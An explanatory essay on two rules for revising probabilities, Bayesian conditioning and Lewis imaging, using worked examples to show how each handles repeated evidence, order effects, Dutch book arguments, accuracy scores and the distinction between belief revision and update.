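# Bayesian conditioning and Lewis imaging: two rules for revising probabilities, and how each handles repeated evidence

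## Degrees of belief, possible worlds and the two rules

Conditioning and imaging are two rules for changing a probability distribution so that a chosen proposition becomes certain. Conditioning, also known as conditionalization, throws out the possibilities in which the proposition is false and scales up the rest. Imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1976, moves the probability of each such possibility to the nearest one in which the proposition is true. Conditioning is the standard account of learning in Bayesian epistemology, which uses probability theory to study how degrees of belief should change. Imaging began as part of a theory of "if" sentences and only later attracted interest as a way of revising beliefs.

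The two rules often give different answers, but under both, learning a proposition again has no effect once it is certain. Yet people often become more confident when they look twice or ask a second person, and they are often right to. Whether the rules can account for this depends a good deal on what people learn the second time.

### Credences, worlds and propositions

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined it by a person's betting rate. In *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2019), Michael Titelbaum objects that people bet inconsistently from one day to the next, and he treats betting as just one of the things credences influence. The link to betting is still useful as a norm. In *Probability and Conditionals* (1970), Stalnaker says that someone with credence r in a proposition should be willing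 to bet on it at odds of r to 1 − r, and unwilling at anything less favorable.

A possible world is a complete way things might be, specified in as much detail as the example needs. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in its worlds, and the credences in all the worlds add up to 1. The usual argument for following these rules is that people whose credences break them can accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out.

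Suppose a gardener wonders whether there was frost in the night. Four worlds are enough, because all that matters is whether there was frost and whether the dahlia leaves are black. The gardener gives frost a credence of 0.2 and thinks that frost would blacken the leaves with probability 0.6. On a night without frost, something else, such as disease, would blacken them with probability 0.1.

| World | Frost? | Leaves black? | Credence |
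|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | 0.12 |
| w2 | yes | no | 0.08 |
| w3 | no | yes | 0.08 |
| w4 | no | no | 0.72 |

The proposition that there was frost is the set containing w1 and w2. The proposition that the leaves are black is the set containing w1 and w3, and its credence is also 0.2.

### Conditioning

The conditional probability of C given A is a ratio:

P(C | A) = P(C and A) / P(A)

Conditional probability measures how probable C is on the assumption that A. Stalnaker justifies the ratio with conditional bets. A bet on frost, on condition that the leaves are black, wins in w1, loses in w3, and is called off in the other two worlds. The fair odds are therefore 0.12 to 0.08, or 3 to 2, which means a probability of 0.6. The formula gives the same result, since 0.12/0.2 = 0.6.

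So far nothing has changed in the gardener's beliefs. Conditioning is the further rule that, on learning A, the new probability of every proposition C should be the old conditional probability of C given A:

P_new(C) = P_old(C and A) / P_old(A)

If the gardener sees black leaves, the credences in w2 and w4 drop to zero. Conditioning divides the credences in w1 and w3 by 0.2, so they rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and their ratio stays 3 to 2.

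The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey gave an early statement of the rule, published in 1931. If p is the fact observed, he wrote, the new degree of belief in q should equal "my degree of belief in q given p before". His wording suggests that p has to be true. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, argues that the rule shouldn't require this. Scientists routinely condition on instrument readings, which can be wrong, so a useful rule has to cover people who become certain of a falsehood.

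Rescorla also argues that conditioning on A is appropriate only when the new certainty in A causes all the other changes in belief. Suppose someone starts with credence 1/4 that a vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is some other color. A look in dim light makes them certain that it is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. "Blue or green" is the strongest proposition they are now certain of, but conditioning on it would give blue and green credence 1/2 each, ignoring the evidence that favors green. The proposition conditioned on has to capture everything the person learned, and sometimes no available proposition does.

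Conditioning is undefined when P(A) = 0, because it would require dividing by zero. In betting terms, a bet conditional on A is certain to be called off if A is already known to be false, so nothing fixes its odds. But people can have reasonable opinions about what would have happened under a condition they are certain is false. Stalnaker's example is whether Kennedy would have won the 1964 election had he not been assassinated.

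### Odds and Bayes factors

The same rule has a second form, which is often easier to use when evidence piles up. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 0.2 in frost means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. To see what learning E does to the odds of a hypothesis H, write the conditional probability of H as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

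This is Bayes' theorem, and it follows from the ratio formula in a line or two. Write the same thing for not-H and divide one equation by the other. P(E) cancels, leaving

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The new odds of H are the old odds times the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A factor above 1 raises the odds of H, a factor below 1 lowers them, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

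For the gardener, black leaves have probability 0.6 given frost and 0.1 given no frost, so the Bayes factor is 6. Multiplying the prior odds of frost, 1/4, by 6 gives 6/4, or 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, as before.

### Imaging

Imaging came out of a problem about conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then C". Stalnaker had proposed that the probability of such a sentence, written A > C, is the conditional probability of C given A. He had also proposed that the sentence is true, roughly, when the least drastic change to the facts that would make A true would also make C true. In the 1976 article, which he reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis proved that the two proposals are incompatible, because outside trivial cases no conditional has probabilities that always match the conditional probabilities. He then worked out that imaging is the way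 of revising probabilities that does match Stalnaker's truth conditions.

For each world v, let v_A be the nearest world to v in which A is true. The probability of a world w after imaging on A is

P_A(w) = the sum of P(v) over all worlds v for which v_A = w

If A is true in a world, that world is its own nearest A-world and keeps its probability. If A is false there, all of its probability moves to the one A-world nearest to it. Probability only moves between worlds, so the total is still 1.

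After imaging on A, the probability of C is the total old probability of the worlds whose nearest A-world is one where C is true. These are the worlds where the conditional A > C is true, so the probability of C after imaging on A equals the old probability of A > C.

This version makes the strong assumption that every world has a single nearest A-world. Schwarz describes a more general version by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, now known as general imaging, which can divide a world's probability among several nearest A-worlds. Lewis accepted the general version, and when he used it in decision theory, he also dropped the assumption that a world where A is already true must keep all its probability. Most presentations retain that assumption.

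Unlike conditioning, imaging can be applied to a proposition with probability zero, as long as the proposition is true in some possible world that the probability can move to. This lets imaging address questions like the one about Kennedy.

### Who decides what is near

The gardener's four credences don't determine which worlds are nearest to which. Imaging the same credences on the same proposition, that the leaves are black, can therefore give different results, depending on where the probability of w2 and w4 moves. If the nearest world with black leaves always has the same weather, w2's 0.08 moves to w1, w4's 0.72 moves to w3, and the credence in frost stays at 0.2. If the nearest world to w4 with black leaves is instead one where there was a frost, w4's 0.72 also moves to w1, and the credence in frost rises to 0.92.

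Stalnaker left this point vague on purpose, as Lewis notes, and Lewis imposed only two formal requirements. Any two worlds must be comparable in how closely they resemble a given world, with ties allowed, and each world must be more similar to itself than any other world is to it. Beyond that, judging similarity means weighing laws of nature against particular facts. Lewis gave special weight to large regions of space and time in which two worlds match perfectly, and thought that extending such a region could justify "a small miracle". He also excluded reasoning from a supposed effect back to a different cause, at least where causes are at issue. By those standards, the gardener should hold the weather fixed and get 0.2. Anyone applying imaging has to supply this judgment about similarity in addition to their credences, while conditioning needs no similarity ordering.

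The example also shows what each rule is usually for. Eva, Shear and Fitelson take conditioning as the representative numerical rule for supposing something in the indicative ("if the leaves are black, there was frost") and imaging as the one for supposing it in the subjunctive ("if the leaves were black, there would have been frost"). For the gardener, the first sentence sounds fairly probable and the second doesn't, because black leaves don't cause frost. Lewis meant imaging for supposition and advised conditioning when one actually learns something. Others have since used imaging as a rule for learning, and Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Imaging Uncertainty*, look for a way to extend it to uncertain evidence. The choice of rule matters in practice because the two agree in every case only in the most trivial models, a result that *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions*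 (2000) credits to Lewis, Gärdenfors and others.

### Three things called "the same evidence again"

A revision rule is idempotent if applying it a second time to the same input changes nothing. It is commutative if the order of the inputs doesn't affect the result. Conditioning has both properties, and imaging in its usual form is also idempotent.

Idempotence does not prevent repetition from strengthening a case, because it only concerns the same *input*, and "the same evidence again" can mean at least three different things.

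Repeated evidence can mean the same proposition encountered twice. The gardener learns at seven that the leaves are black and recalls it at noon. The proposition is the same set of worlds both times, and by noon the gardener's credence in it is already 1, so the gardener should not multiply the odds of frost by 6 again.

It can also mean the same kind of experience. The gardener looks at the leaves in poor light and gets an impression of something dark, then looks again a minute later and gets the same impression. It isn't obvious what proposition, if any, the gardener has learned. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this point with a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The glimpse shifts the observer's credences about the cloth's color, but there may be no English sentence that captures what the glimpse was like. Jeffrey's rule, a generalization of conditioning, works from the shifted credences.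 The second glimpse is a new event, even if it feels just like the first, and how much it should count depends on how it is related to the first. If the same shadow fell on the leaves both times, perhaps the second glimpse should count for very little.

Finally, it can mean a new report with the same content. In Titelbaum's example, two newspapers both report that the Yankees won last night. A reader learns a different proposition from each: that the first paper reports a win, and then that the second does. These propositions are true in different sets of worlds, and the reader can be certain of one without being certain of the other. Idempotence therefore doesn't stop the second report from raising the reader's credence that the Yankees won.

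Which description applies can depend on how much detail the worlds specify. If they specify only who won the game, both reports must be represented by the proposition that the Yankees won. Conditioning on the first report then makes the reader certain of the result, and the second changes nothing. If the worlds also specify what each paper printed, the reader can condition on the first report and remain unsure who won, so the second may still change the reader's degree of belief.

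## Three possible worlds: one proposition learned once, then again

A woman wonders where her cat is. It may be in the kitchen (w1), in the hall (w2) or on the step outside the hall door (w3), and her credences in these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let A be the proposition that the cat is indoors, which is true at w1 and w2. The step is beside the hall, so we take w2 to be the nearest A-world to w3. She now learns A and nothing else.

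Her credence in A was 0.8. Conditioning removes w3 and divides the other two credences by 0.8. Imaging moves w3's credence of 0.2 to w2 and leaves w1's unchanged.

| World | Where the cat is | Before | After conditioning on A | After imaging on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | kitchen | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| w2 | hall | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| w3 | step | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules make her certain that the cat is indoors. If she conditions, she should still look in the kitchen first, but if she images, she has no reason to search either room first.

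### Two ways to change as little as possible

Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, held that each rule makes a minimal revision, in its own sense of "minimal". Both rules take 0.2 from w3 but distribute it differently. Conditioning in effect sends 0.125 to the kitchen and 0.075 to the hall, in proportion to the probabilities those worlds already had, while imaging sends all of it to the hall.

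Imaging is minimal because it moves probability no farther than necessary. Lewis writes that it involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds". Conditioning fails this test because it moves 0.125 from the step to the kitchen, even though the hall is nearer.

Conditioning is minimal because it preserves the relative probabilities of the ways A could be true. The kitchen was 5/3 times as probable as the hall, and it still is. This property is called rigidity. Probabilities conditional on A stay the same, so P(w1 | A) is 0.625 before and after. Imaging changes it to 0.5. In Lewis's example, three worlds start with 1/3 each, and imaging leaves the two surviving worlds with 1/3 and 2/3, so imaging can create a difference between the worlds' probabilities as well as remove one.

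Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, describe the contrast as one between global and local similarity. Among the credence functions that make A certain, conditioning picks the one most similar overall to the old one. Imaging goes world by world, moving each world's probability to the most similar world where A is true. Calling a revision minimal therefore doesn't settle which rule to use. But if the cat's owner has learned only that the cat is indoors, it is hard to see why the hall should become as probable as the kitchen.

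### Why Lewis wanted another rule

Lewis turned to imaging because of his triviality result, which shows that no conditional "if A, then C" has a probability equal to P(C | A) in every probability distribution. If one did, P(C | A) would equal P(C) whenever A is compatible with both C and not-C, which is absurd in any language that can express three mutually exclusive possibilities.

The proof is short enough to run on the cat. Let C be the proposition that the cat is in the kitchen. After conditioning on C, the owner is certain of C, so the conditional "if the cat is indoors, it is in the kitchen" would have to have probability 1. After conditioning on not-C, it would have to have probability 0. Its probability now is the average of those two values, weighted by P(C) and P(not-C):

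1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

But P(C | A) is 0.625, so the conditional cannot have the probability it was supposed to have.

The proof assumes that people can change their beliefs by conditioning on C and on not-C, which can be questioned on two grounds. "The cat is not in the kitchen" may be too unspecific to be anyone's total evidence, and people may never become fully certain of their evidence. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, proved the result again under weaker assumptions. It still holds if people condition only on the members of some finite partition of evidence propositions, and it also holds if they use Jeffrey's rule and don't become certain of their evidence. He conceded that his arguments don't apply to a conditional whose meaning varies with the credences of the person using it.

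Imaging gives the probabilities of Stalnaker's conditional. "If the cat were indoors, it would be in the kitchen" is true at w1. It is false at w2, where the cat is in the hall, and at w3, because the cat is in the hall at the nearest indoor world. Its probability is 0.5. The corresponding conditional about the hall is true at w2 and w3, so its probability is also 0.5. These are the imaged credences in the table.

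### Dividing a world's probability

Suppose now that the step lies between two doors, one to the hall and one to the kitchen, and that neither room is nearer. General imaging can divide the 0.2 between them. Leitgeb, in *Imaging all the People*, writes the rule with a transfer function T, where T_A(v, w) is the fraction of v's probability that goes to w when one images on A:

P_A(w) = the sum of P(v) × T_A(v, w) over all worlds v

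The fractions leaving each world add up to 1. An even split gives the kitchen 0.6 and the hall 0.4. A split of 5/8 to 3/8 gives 0.625 and 0.375, the same result as conditioning.

That last match depends on the starting credences. If someone else begins with 0.3 for the kitchen, 0.5 for the hall and 0.2 for the step, conditioning gives the kitchen 0.375, while imaging with the same 5/8 share gives it 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425. General imaging uses fractions that depend on the worlds and on A and are the same for everyone, whereas conditioning calculates them from each person's credences.

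Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, built a framework that covers both rules. For each starting world and each proposition, a selection function picks a set of worlds, and a distribution function divides the starting world's probability among them. Lewis's imaging is the case where the selection function always picks a single world. One way to get conditioning is to always select all the worlds where the learned proposition is true and divide each starting world's probability among them in proportion to their current credences.

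Their main theorem is that the probability of the conditional equals the updated credence in every case only if the selection function always picks exactly one world. The two-door step shows how the equality can fail otherwise. In their semantics, "if the cat were indoors, it would be in the kitchen" is true at a world only if the cat is in the kitchen in *all* the nearest indoor worlds. That holds only at w1, so the conditional has probability 0.5, while the updated credence in the kitchen is 0.6. For the hall, the figures are 0.3 and 0.4. The probabilities of the two conditionals add up to only 0.8 because neither is true at w3.

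### Averages, and groups of people

A mixture of several probability distributions is a weighted average of them. A rule preserves mixtures if updating the average gives the same result as averaging the updates. In *Imaging and conditionalization* (1982), Gärdenfors proved that a rule that takes any distribution and any possible proposition to a new distribution preserves mixtures if and only if it is general imaging with some fixed transfer function. The formula above shows why general imaging preserves mixtures, since it multiplies each P(v) by a fixed number. Conditioning does not preserve them in general, because it divides by P(A), which can differ from one distribution to the next.

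Leitgeb applied the theorem to groups. A common way to form a group's credences is linear pooling, a weighted average of the members' credences. If the members condition, the result usually depends on whether they pool before or after learning.

In his example, a fruit basket holds an apple and a banana, just a pear, or just an apple. One person's credences in these three possibilities are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and a second person's are 1/3 each. They weigh their opinions equally, and they learn that there is no banana in the basket. If each conditions and they then average, the group's credence that there is an apple is 7/20. If they average first and then condition, it is 1/3. With imaging, if the apple-only world is the nearest to the world with an apple and a banana, both orders give 1/2.

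The discrepancy under conditioning arises because conditioning the average changes the two people's weights from 1/2 each to 5/9 and 4/9. The first person gains weight because she had given "no banana" a probability of 5/6, while the second had given it 2/3. A group that wants a single well-defined update may find this awkward. Leitgeb recommends imaging only for groups whose members share a transfer function and have learned of a change in the world, such as someone taking the banana. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Quintana instead favor changing the pooling method to imprecise pooling, which gives the group a set of distributions, because no precise method is compatible with as many learning rules.

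When one person is weighing rival hypotheses, however, evidence is supposed to cause this reweighting. A person's credences are a mixture of what they would believe under each hypothesis, and conditioning shifts weight to the hypotheses that made the evidence more probable. By contrast, if the nearest A-world to each excluded world always agrees with it about a hypothesis, imaging on A leaves the credence in that hypothesis unchanged, however probable the hypothesis made A. That is why the gardener's credence in frost stayed at 0.2. Under imaging, evidence can support a hypothesis only if some probability moves from worlds where the hypothesis is false to worlds where it is true, and whether this happens depends on the judgments of nearness.

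### Learning A a second time

Suppose the cat's owner now receives the proposition A again. Under conditioning, her credence in A is already 1, so for any proposition C

P_new(C and A) / P_new(A) = P_new(C) / 1 = P_new(C)

The kitchen stays at 0.625 and the hall at 0.375. The odds form gives the same answer. For any hypothesis she still considers possible but not certain, A now has probability 1 whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

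Under imaging, the proof relies on each A-world being its own nearest A-world, a condition that Eva and colleagues call Centering. After the first round, all the probability is in A-worlds. In the second round, each A-world keeps its probability, so the credences stay at 0.5 and 0.5. The same proof works for general imaging as long as every A-world keeps all its probability.

Versions that give up this condition need not be idempotent. Suppose a transfer function for A moves all of the step's probability and a tenth of the kitchen's to the hall each time. The kitchen's probability falls to 0.45 after the first round and 0.405 after the second. Idempotence can also fail if imaging does not make the proposition certain. Leitgeb allows for a grab at the banana that succeeds 90% of the time, leaving a tenth of the probability in the world where the banana is still there. Applying the same transfer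 again would move 90% of that remainder. This would be a sensible model of a second grab, but not of a second report of the first grab.

### Two propositions in two orders

Idempotence applies only when the same proposition is learned twice in a row. For a case where something else is learned in between, suppose that a shed has two keys, which normally hang on a hook. Let A now be the proposition that Ann has a key, and B the proposition that Ben has one. There are four worlds: neither has a key (0.4), only Ann does (0.2), only Ben does (0.2), or both do (0.2). The prior credences in A and B are both 0.4.

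Suppose also that the "only Ann" and "only Ben" worlds are nearest to each other. If only Ben has a key, the smallest change that gives Ann one is to put Ben's key in her pocket, leaving the other on the hook. From the world where neither has a key, the nearest world where Ann has one is the world where only she does, and likewise for Ben. Someone who images on A, then on B, and then on A again has these credences:

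| Stage | Neither | Only Ann | Only Ben | Both | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| After B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After A again | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

After learning that Ann has a key (A) and then that Ben has one (B), this person is 80% sure that Ann doesn't. Their credence in A is now 0.2, lower than before they learned anything. If they learn B first and then A, their credence in A ends at 1 and their credence in B at 0.2. Imaging on the single proposition "A and B" gives a third result, because it moves all the probability to the world where both have keys.

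Conditioning puts all the probability on "both" in each of these cases. Whichever proposition comes first, the final credence in any C is P(C and A and B) / P(A and B). Learning A again as a third step would change nothing under conditioning, but it does change the probabilities under imaging, because the person was no longer certain of A after learning B.

The order effect depends on the similarity judgments. If "both" were the nearest B-world to "only Ann" and the nearest A-world to "only Ben", imaging would end with all the probability on "both" in either order. But the definition of imaging doesn't require this. Eva and Hartmann mention an objection, which they associate with the philosopher James Joyce, that imaging isn't a genuinely evidential rule because it doesn't preserve evidence already known. They remain neutral on whether imaging is only for counterfactual suppositions. The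 example of the keys supports the objection if both messages describe the same unchanging situation. If the keys might have changed hands between messages, a credence of 0.2 that Ann still has one is less strange.

### A sure loss for someone who plans to image

The best-known argument for conditioning resembles the sure-loss argument for the basic rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept but that together guarantee a loss. The argument for conditioning uses a diachronic Dutch book, in which the bets come at different times. In *Why conditionalize?* (2010), Lewis recalls writing up the argument as a course handout in 1972. Paul Teller published it, with credit to Lewis, in "Conditionalization and Observation" (1973). *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) gives its conclusion as the claim that, in certain natural learning scenarios, every rule other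 than conditioning is open to a diachronic Dutch book.

The cat's owner now plans to image if she learns that the cat is indoors. A bookmaker knows her credences and her plan, but not where the cat is. They trade as follows.

1. She pays 0.625 for a bet that returns 1 if the cat is in the kitchen and nothing if it is in the hall. If the cat is outdoors, she gets her 0.625 back. This is a fair price by her lights, because P(w1 | A) = 0.625.
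2. She pays 0.05 for a second bet, which returns 0.0625 if the cat is indoors. This is also fair, since 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05.
3. She finds out whether the cat is indoors. If it is, she images, and her credence in the kitchen is now 0.5. She sells the first bet back to the bookmaker for 0.5.

If the cat is indoors, she loses 0.125 on the first bet and makes 0.0125 on the second, for a net loss of 0.1125. If it is outdoors, she gets her stake back on the first bet and loses 0.05 on the second. She loses either way, although she considered each trade fair when she made it.

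The second bet makes her lose when the cat is outdoors, where the first bet alone would break even. The bookmaker can choose its size. If it returns 0.125 and costs 0.1, she loses 0.1 wherever the cat is. If she planned to raise her probability for the kitchen above 0.625, the bookmaker would buy the first bet from her and sell it back at the higher price. If she plans to condition, she resells at 0.625 and this scheme fails.

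#### Plans and what she learns

The argument works only if the owner has a plan for revising her credences. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that simply choosing new credences after learning something doesn't expose her to a Dutch book. The bookmaker has to know in advance whether her credence will end up above or below 0.625 to decide whether to sell her the first bet or buy it from her. So the argument rules out planning to image, but not imaging on a whim. This is little help to anyone who recommends imaging as a general rule for learning, since following a rule means having a plan.

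The sure-loss argument also requires that she learn exactly A or exactly not-A. Suppose she hears the news from a neighbor who would always mention the cat if it was in the hall, would mention it 60% of the time if it was in the kitchen, and says nothing if it is outdoors. Her prior credence times the chance of a report is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the kitchen and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the hall, so conditioning on his report gives each 0.5. These are the imaged credences, but she reached them by conditioning on something stronger than A. The argument does not count against someone who learns the neighbor's report and plans accordingly. *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* shows more generally that imaging on A can always be redescribed as conditioning on some proposition that entails A, if one uses Popper functions, which allow conditional probabilities even when the condition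 has probability zero.

She also cannot be mistaken about what she has learned. Lewis accepted this restriction and thought that it separates ideal agents from people. An ideal agent never mistakes the evidence, so it should condition all the way to certainty. If it kept some credence that it was mistaken, a bookmaker could sell it insurance against mistakes it never makes. People do make mistakes, and Lewis thought it would be unreasonable for them to rule out a misreading forever. For them he favored something like Jeffrey's rule. This view gives up full conditioning for people, but it doesn't support imaging.

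#### Why should the bets matter?

Most people never meet a bookmaker who knows their credences, and they can refuse to bet. They may also value money differently as they win or lose it. In *Coherence*, Skyrms argues that worries of this kind about Dutch books for the basic rules of probability concern the "dramatic device" and do not affect the underlying logic. The cat example can be read in the same way. The owner's current credences imply that a bet on the kitchen is worth 0.625 if the cat is indoors, but she plans to value it at 0.5 in that case. A bookmaker can use this mismatch to make her lose money, but the mismatch exists even if she never bets.

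A more serious worry is that the same style of argument also supports Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should defer to their future credences. Suppose the owner expects that a strong drink will leave her certain the cat is in the kitchen, wherever it actually is. Under Reflection, she should be certain of it now. She has good reason not to be, even though a bookmaker who knows about the drink can exploit the difference between her present and future credences.

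Some philosophers have tried to keep the argument for conditioning while rejecting the one for Reflection. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the Dutch book argument for Reflection fallacious, but defends a weaker principle that, under suitable conditions, rules out *implementing* shifts that violate Reflection. Conditioning follows as a special case. The owner can expect the drink to distort her beliefs without endorsing the distortion, whereas someone who adopts imaging as a policy endorses the change it produces.

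Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to separate good arguments from bad. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test sets too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* offers another account, on which the argument for Reflection fails and it remains open whether the argument for conditioning succeeds. So it is unsettled whether a sure loss over time always reveals irrationality. Still, the owner who plans to image cannot blame drink or some other distortion. She would have to explain why learning only that the cat is indoors should make her value the same bet differently.

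### Expected accuracy

A second argument for conditioning is based on which plan a person currently expects to bring her credences closest to the truth, rather than on bets. One measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score. It is the sum, over all the worlds, of the squared difference between her credence in a world and that world's truth value (1 for the actual world and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better.

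If she plans to condition, she will score 0.28125 if the cat is in the kitchen and 0.78125 if it is in the hall. If she plans to image, she will score 0.5 in either room. If the cat is outdoors, she will learn that and score 0 on both plans. Weighting by her current credences gives these expected scores:

- Conditioning: 0.5 × 0.28125 + 0.3 × 0.78125 = 0.375
- Imaging: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.4

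Conditioning does better, and no other plan for the same evidence has a lower expected Brier score.

The calculation scores her indoor plan only in the worlds where she would carry it out. Scoring it in the step world as well favors a different plan. Eva and Hartmann describe a rule from Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew (2010) that also maximizes accuracy by the Brier score. When the evidence is certain, this rule divides the excluded probability equally among the remaining worlds, which would leave the kitchen at 0.6 and the hall at 0.4. These numbers come from requiring her to be certain of A and then minimizing her expected score over all three worlds. Eva and Hartmann note that the result matches a form of general imaging in which all the A-worlds are equally near. But once she is certain that the cat is indoors, it is unclear why she should care how accurate her credences would be if it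 were on the step.

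## A book put on the floor: news of a change versus news of a fact

The bets on the cat all concerned where it was at a single moment, and it did not move while its owner was learning. Imaging is easier to defend when the news is that something has moved. The standard example comes from the computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*.

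A librarian knows that a book and a magazine are in the next room, one on the floor and the other on the table. Her credence that the book is on the floor is 0.5. In one version, she glances through the door and sees the book on the floor. In the other, she sees nothing but learns that someone has told a robot to put the book on the floor. The robot always obeys, leaves the book alone if it is already there, and never touches the magazine.

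| What is on the floor | Before | After the glance, by conditioning | After the robot's work, by imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Magazine only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

After the glance, she can be sure that the magazine is on the table. Imaging would be wrong here, because it would move 0.5 to "both", which she had already ruled out. In the robot case, if the book was already on the floor, nothing has changed, and if the magazine was, both are there now. Moving the book doesn't move the magazine, so her credence that the magazine is on the floor should stay at 0.5. Conditioning would wrongly make her certain that it is on the table.

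### Revision and update

Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which brings beliefs into line with a world that has changed. They were writing about sets of sentences that a person or computer accepts outright, without credences. The usual rules for changing such a set came from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and are known by their initials as AGM. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the AGM rules fit only revision, and wrote other rules, now called KM, for update.

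Each set has one rule that most distinguishes it from the other. In AGM, this rule is Preservation, which requires a person to keep all their beliefs if the news is consistent with everything they believe. The librarian believes that exactly one item is on the floor. "The book is on the floor" is consistent with this, so she keeps the belief and infers that the magazine is on the table.

Under Compositionality, the distinctive KM rule, she changes each world separately and then believes whatever is true in all the results. "Book only" stays the same, and "magazine only" becomes "both". The book is on the floor in each result, but the magazine is on the floor in only one, so she ends up with no opinion about the magazine. She also rightly loses her belief that exactly one item is on the floor, although the news did not contradict it.

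Sometimes a change reveals a fact that was already true. Rens (2015), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, recounts an example that Craig Boutilier used against KM update. Someone believes that a beaker contains an acid and dips in a piece of litmus paper, which turns red in an acid and blue in a base. It comes out blue. The paper has changed, but the sensible conclusion is that the beaker never contained an acid. KM update can't reach this conclusion. It has to start from a world where the beaker holds an acid, so only an extraordinary change, such as someone switching the contents, could explain the blue paper.

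Rens combines the two steps in one formula. If only one event could have occurred, it reduces to

P_new(w) = O(A, w) × [the sum of P(v) × T(v, w) over all worlds v] / N

Here T(v, w) is the probability that the event turns world v into world w, O(A, w) is the probability of observing A in w, and N is the number that makes the new credences add up to 1. The part in square brackets has the same form as general imaging, and the rest is conditioning on the observation.

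Suppose the robot fails one time in ten, leaving the book where it was. After the order, the librarian's credences are 0.5 for "book only", 0.45 for "both" and 0.05 for "magazine only". If she then sees the book on the floor, she rules out "magazine only" and divides the other two by 0.95, which gives about 0.526 for "book only" and 0.474 for "both". Her credence that the magazine is on the floor falls from 0.5 to about 0.474, because seeing the book there is weak evidence that it was there before the order.

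### Giving the order twice

If the robot is reliable, repeating the order changes no probabilities, because the book is already on the floor in every world to which the librarian gives any credence. KM has a rule that updating on something already believed changes nothing. The second order would matter if someone had picked up the book in the meantime, just as hearing again that Ann had a key mattered after the news about Ben. It would also matter if the robot sometimes failed, for the same reason that a second grab at the banana would.

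Hearing the order repeated might even make the librarian suspect that the first attempt had failed. Neither revision nor update allows for this. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that both assume an observation carries no information beyond its content. Their example is a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston and may learn from this observation that cable television is available in Nepal.

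Some instructions have a further effect each time they are carried out. One of Katsuno and Mendelzon's examples of an update is an instruction to raise an employee's salary by 5%, which raises it by 10.25% if carried out twice. The instruction describes a change from whatever the salary was before, whereas "the book is on the floor" describes a state, and once that state holds, there is nothing left to do. The two raises therefore correspond to two different propositions about the salary at different times.

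### Putting dates on the propositions

The difference between revision and update may depend more on language than on the world. Friedman and Halpern argue that revision requires propositions to be static, but not the world. "The book is on the floor" can be true at noon and false an hour later, but adding the time, as in "the book is on the floor at noon", gives a proposition whose truth doesn't change.

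The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains that Katsuno and Mendelzon themselves proposed attaching times to sentences. Suppose the librarian knows that exactly one item was on the floor at noon. If she learns that the book was there at noon, she can conclude that the magazine was not, but if she learns that the book was there at one o'clock, after the robot had been in, she can conclude nothing about the magazine.

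When propositions are dated, each possible world is a whole history, and conditioning can handle both kinds of news. Suppose that at noon the librarian has a credence of 0.3 that someone will order the reliable robot to move the book before one o'clock, whichever item is on the floor.

| On the floor at noon | Order given? | On the floor at one | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book only | no | book only | 0.35 |
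| Book only | yes | book only | 0.15 |
| Magazine only | no | magazine only | 0.35 |
| Magazine only | yes | both | 0.15 |

If she learns that someone gave the order, she conditions on the second and fourth histories and has 0.5 for "book only" and 0.5 for "both", the same values that imaging gave. If she learns that the book was on the floor at noon, she becomes certain that the magazine was not. If she looks in at one o'clock and sees the book on the floor, but doesn't know whether the robot has been there, three histories remain, with a total credence of 0.65. Conditioning then gives "book only" 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77, and "both" about 0.23. Neither column of the first table is right for this case, because she doesn't know whether she is seeing an old fact or the result of a change.

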